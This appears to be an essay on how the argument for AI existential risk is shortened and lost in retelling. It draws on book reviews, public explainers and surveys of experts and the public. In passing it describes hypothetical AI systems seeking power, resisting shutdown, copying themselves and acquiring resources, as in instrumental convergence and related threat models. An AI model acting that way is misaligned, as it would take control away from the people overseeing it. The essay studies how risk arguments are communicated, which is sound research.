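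MIRI was deliberately blunt. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, it thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to a clear one, while people who favour gradual measures think a moderate message keeps them on good terms with governments, universities and companies. Alexander adds that both sides honestly believe what they say, and that each happens to think its own message is also better public relations.

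Readers needed a shorter account. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* puts Yudkowsky's main series of posts at 1.2 to 1.4 million words and notes that much of the writing around it assumes readers know his concepts. This reviewer wanted one simple, clear version of the argument and mostly found it in the book. The reviewer who had hoped for an explanation of the 2023 statement was disappointed. That reviewer had expected a detailed account of how modern AI systems work, why advanced ones could be dangerous and why current safety efforts are likely to fail.

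Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible and up to date than its authors' earlier work, but also "significantly less coherent". She complained of examples that don't quite make sense and premises the book doesn't fully explain. Leaving a premise unexplained is different from omitting it, because readers can still see the premise and disagree with it.

Collier said that the book was not written for people like her, who had already read millions of words of these debates, and that she couldn't guess whether newcomers would find it convincing. A specialist knows the full argument, so she can spot a gap that a newcomer would miss. Research on the illusion of explanatory depth suggests that a newcomer's satisfaction with an argument is weak evidence that it is complete. But a specialist may also expect a premise from an earlier version of the argument that this version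 might not need.

*Contra Collier on IABIED*, whose title uses the book's initials, agrees with Collier that details matter, but its writer found her review disappointing. The writer preferred Alexander's and Peter Wildeford's reviews because they examined disagreements without losing sight of the big picture. These judgments of the reviews can't establish whether a particular premise is necessary. Testing that would require writing out the book's argument, removing the premise and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

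Reviews also retell arguments, and more people see their titles than read them. Jakub Kraus titled his 2025 review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Someone who sees only that title learns that the argument depends on three unsettled questions but not what they are, so they know the argument's conclusion and Kraus's assessment of it without the reasoning behind either.

### Shortening an argument for the public

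*The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay*, a 2024 LessWrong post ("Yud" is Yudkowsky), argues that people who explain AI risk to the public often shorten and simplify the words without thinking hard enough about what the reader needs to learn. The post does not object to short explanations in themselves.

One example, from a set of summaries by Grace and Nathan Young, packs so many unfamiliar ideas into a single point that a newcomer would understand each word but not the sentence. The post suggests replacing it with four steps. The first is that people have mostly built technology by understanding how it works. The second is that machine learning produces systems that give the desired results without anyone specifying how. The third is that such a system could easily behave in ways nobody wants, and the fourth is that if it were powerful, the consequences could be catastrophic.

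This is still an argument, because a reader who doubts the third step can see how that affects the fourth. But it is incomplete, since it doesn't explain why people would deploy a system they understood so poorly or why they couldn't switch it off.

Another example comes from a post about a poster for the campaign group Pause AI. The poster contrasted an ordinary AI, which learns chess by playing it, with an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which invents a chess AI and uses it as a tool. The writer's partner saw the poster and thought it made an AGI look like an AI that makes chess AIs. The poster had kept a detail but lost the main point, that an AGI can do many different kinds of task. Checking each claim for accuracy might not have caught the problem, because an AGI could build a chess program.

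The third example compares humans and advanced AI with apes and humans. In the original summary, the question was whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The post describes this as too strange and proposes a version about chimpanzees, which are stronger than people but less powerful because they are less intelligent. The question then becomes whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists.

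Readers disagreed about whether this was an improvement. One preferred the orangutans because the odd question points directly at the possibility that AI developers are inventing something more powerful than themselves. The new version is easier to follow but loses that point. Another reader rejected both versions, arguing that apes did not invent humans and that evolution is nothing like the way companies train AI, so the comparison is not evidence. If that is right, clearer wording can't fix the argument, though it would help more people see what is wrong with it.

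The post's writer says they relied on instinct and conversations. However, the post mentions that when someone tested the original summaries, the overloaded one did worse than average and the one about orangutans ranked in the middle. A drama teacher who also hosts trivia nights commented that, of the roughly 100 people they deal with regularly, perhaps ten would understand the improved examples after 20 seconds of attention. The writer found that believable.

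The writer checks an explanation by imagining asking a reader to summarise it and considering what a convincing answer would contain. It would be better to ask a real reader and, like Claidière and colleagues, check both whether the argument persuaded her and whether she could pass it on.

One commenter proposed that campaigners skip the difficult argument and warn that uncontrolled AI research leads to dictatorship, because everyone can understand that a dictator with obedient machines would no longer have to keep his subordinates happy. The commenter expects a self-improving AI to overthrow the dictator, but doubts that the public needs to believe this if the easier argument leads to the same policies. That might work for a while, but if a democratic government then took over AI research, people who had supported the policies out of fear of dictatorship could reasonably stop supporting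 them, and the danger the commenter believes in would be as great as before.

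## Surveys of who knows the reasoning behind AI risk claims

Comparing texts can show how an argument changed, but finding out how many people know the reasoning behind it requires asking them. Most surveys about AI risk record a probability or agreement with a statement, and only a few include questions meant to find out the reasons for the answer.

### What AI experts know of the argument

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who had taken graduate-level courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10 percent replied. The sample included few safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. People already interested in AI risk may also have been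 more likely to answer.

Respondents rated how well they knew various technical terms, including four from AI safety. The remainder in each row knew the term "a little".

| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
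| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (designing AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

Nearly two thirds of these experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to seek power and avoid being shut down. Yet much of the case for concern relies on this idea.

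But people can know an idea without knowing its technical name. About 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 percent (63 + 51 − 100) agreed with this statement even though they knew no more about instrumental convergence than its name. Some may have worked out that a system can't reach its goal once someone has switched it off. Others may have been thinking of films. The statement's wording fits both explanations, because the drives emerge "spontaneously" in it, whereas in the argument they follow from having a goal.

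People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means the two answers share about 5 percent of their variation. The contrast was larger for scalable oversight. Of those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

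Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. But concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI read about it and pick up the vocabulary. The survey included an experiment that could have helped settle this. Each respondent read one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and one a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. Only 87 people continued past this stage, and each had read just one short passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

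The survey's own findings have lost qualifications in retelling. Its abstract reports that only 21 percent of experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. A month later, *The Economics of p(doom)* credited Field with showing that disagreement among experts "follows partly from" their different exposure to safety ideas. This dropped Field's "may" and presented a correlation as a cause.

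### Judging an argument that someone else supplies

Recognising an argument is easier than producing one. A person who reads that power helps with almost any goal only has to decide whether it sounds right. To come up with it herself, she must first notice that there needs to be a reason why an AI system would seek power, and then remember or invent one. Polls that show people an argument therefore can't measure whether they could have given it themselves.

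AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the summaries by Grace and Nathan Young mentioned earlier, gives each argument in a few steps, followed by counterarguments. The "second species" argument, for example, extends the comparison with apes to all animals that humans dominate through superior abilities. One counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't obviously dominated them.

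Grace and Young (2024), in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, tested arguments for AI risk on about 570 Americans in four polls. Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was and then estimated the probability again. In the main poll of 500 participants, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. In an earlier round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it.

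The arguments that raised probabilities most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand: people using AI to pursue values that others would find catastrophic, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for humans to control. Arguments about AI systems as a new kind of agent raised probabilities less. The poll included eleven arguments, and only about 45 people read each one, so their exact order is not reliable.

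One of the eleven arguments was a decoy whose only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their probabilities. One reader pointed out that participants may have found it a good argument about music. If so, rating an argument as compelling doesn't show that a person has checked whether its premises support the conclusion about extinction.

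The appeal to expert opinion did worst, possibly because of its numbers, as another reader noticed. It cites expert estimates of about 0.4 to 5 percent, while the median participant started at 11 percent, so most participants learned that experts were less worried than they were. The result is therefore poor evidence that the public distrusts experts.

When Grace and Young invited readers to vote on the list of ten arguments about AI risk, one told AI Impacts that they were concerned about AI but that none of the arguments explained why. Another said the list was missing instrumental convergence. A third said they had often voted no because they had judged whether a catastrophe was likely, not whether it was possible. A person who knows and accepts every step of an argument can still vote no in such a poll.

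### Sceptics who can state the other side's case

A more demanding test is to ask people for the arguments of those they disagree with. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that did this in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" (skilled generalist forecasters), and 11 people concerned about AI. In an earlier tournament, the sceptics had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 percent and given reasons that impressed the researchers or other participants.

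The two groups argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The researchers asked the sceptics to read an essay series by Holden Karnofsky and other material on existential risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views.

The two groups' forecasts hardly converged. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the response of governments and the public to AI, rather than anything the sceptics had told them.

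At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics described the case for concern largely as the concerned group did. Both groups mentioned that alignment is technically difficult, progress has been fast, developers have incentives to be careless, and instrumental convergence is likely. The concerned group also knew the sceptics' main points, including that many separate things would have to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard.

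The sceptics listed the precautionary argument, that people should be very careful about an extremely dangerous outcome even if it is unlikely, much more often than the concerned group did. A sceptic would understandably find this the best reason to worry, because it doesn't depend on a high probability. A listener who learned the case for concern from these sceptics might think it was mainly about caution against an unlikely outcome, which is not how someone with a 25 percent forecast sees it.

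Rosenberg and colleagues themselves judged how well the lists matched, and they did not report how many people gave each argument. They also acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than the ability to summarise. Still, the participants had to produce the arguments unaided, and the sceptics' continued doubt is hard to explain by their never having heard the reasons.

The researchers then looked for the premises that divided the groups. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They gave similar median probabilities that powerful AI would exist by 2100, at 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned group.

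Part of the gap came from the project's definition of existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Under that definition, the difficulty of killing everyone was a strong objection. It is a weaker objection to Carlsmith, whose fifth premise requires only that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power. When the researchers asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. But the groups remained far apart on the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of people before 2100, which the sceptics put at 1 percent and the concerned group at 32 percent.

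Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, traces some of the disagreement to how much people trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Such a sceptic might reject Carlsmith's conclusion without being able to say which of his premises is false, because she expects any argument that long to contain an error.

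### The reasons the public gives

Surveys of the general public seldom ask for reasons, partly because reading thousands of written answers is expensive. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, decided against an open question about extinction in its large survey because of the time and cost, though it noted that open questions have the advantage of not suggesting a risk to respondents.

An open-ended question can still measure only whether people know the conclusion, not whether they know the reasoning behind it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. An early survey found that about 7 percent of Americans included AI, and a later report was titled *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The group also counts "robots" and "computers" as answers, so it counts someone who gives one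 of them because they remember a film as aware of the risk.

For reasons, the best recent source is Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), based on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. It found that 57 percent rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. The survey asked people for the main reason in their own words, and these were the most common answers from those who saw high risks:

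| Main reason | Share of those who see high risks |
|---|---|
| AI erodes human skills and connections | 27% |
| AI makes it harder to know what is true | 18% |
| People may be unable to control AI | 17% |
| Criminals and others will misuse AI | 11% |

Only the third answer is close to Carlsmith's argument, and about one adult in ten gave it (17 percent of 57 percent). One man in this group wrote that the technology would advance too quickly for society to anticipate the results, so regulation would come too late. His reason supports his conclusion, but his argument has no premise about the goals AI systems would have.

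A year later, The Argument (2026), a magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters and found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. The 17-point gap between this figure and Pew's one in ten does not measure how many people believe the conclusion without knowing the reasoning. Pew asked about risks to society in general and asked only for the main reason, so someone who put misinformation first may also have been able to explain how people could lose control of AI. The two surveys also questioned different people at different times.

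Experts, too, can sincerely agree with a statement of concern about AI risk when they read it in a survey and still worry more about something else. When the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named existential risks. In Field's much smaller sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

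Public opinion may also have changed since these polls. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation post brought the debate to millions of people. They learned that AI researchers put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent or more. Many of them presumably heard this figure before the argument for it, or never heard the argument. If a survey found that they couldn't explain the figure, that would not be evidence about how well arguments survive retelling, because what they had heard included no argument.

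### Telling a lost premise from one that never arrived

None of these surveys can show that respondents' reasons disappeared in retelling. Suppose a woman says that AI could cause a catastrophe, but when asked why, she doesn't mention the incentives to build dangerous systems. The person who told her may have left that premise out. She may have heard it and forgotten it, or never have heard any version of the argument. She may remember it and think it is false. Or she may prefer another reason, such as misuse by criminals.

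To separate these, a researcher would need to know what a respondent had read or heard. One way is to ask all participants to explain why AI might be dangerous, then assign them at random to four groups. The first would read Carlsmith's argument, the second a retelling by someone in the first group, the third only his conclusion, and the fourth something unrelated. Everyone would write another explanation immediately afterwards and again a month later. The researcher would show them a list of premises only after the last explanation, and ask which ones they had read and which they accepted.

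| What happened to the premise | What the researcher would see |
|---|---|
| A teller left it out | It is in Carlsmith's text but not in the retelling the person read |
| The person forgot it | It is in her first explanation after reading but not in the one a month later |
| She never heard it | It was not in her assigned text or its source, and she gave no sign of knowing it beforehand |
| She rejects it | She recognises it on the list and says it is false |
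| Another reason replaced it | She still accepts the conclusion but now supports it with a reason that was not in her text |

More than one of these can be true of the same person, since somebody who forgets a premise may then replace it. The list should include some invented premises, because people may claim to recognise anything that sounds sensible. The group that reads only the conclusion is also important. If its members mention incentives as often as people who read the whole argument, finding that premise in an explanation is no evidence that it survived, because people may have reconstructed it.

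Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, had nearly the right participants. They surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case in his book, then discussed objections with Kestin and took questions. They matched 89 people's answers from before and after the event. The average estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

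Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their confidence also rose more than other groups', by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous.

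Researchers rarely know what argument their respondents have heard. Here they did, and a recording exists to check answers against. But they didn't ask anyone to write the argument down. The newcomers left more worried and more confident, but people readily overestimate how well they can justify a belief, so their confidence doesn't show that they could explain the argument. Asking them to write it down as they left, and again by email a month later, would have shown how many could explain it.
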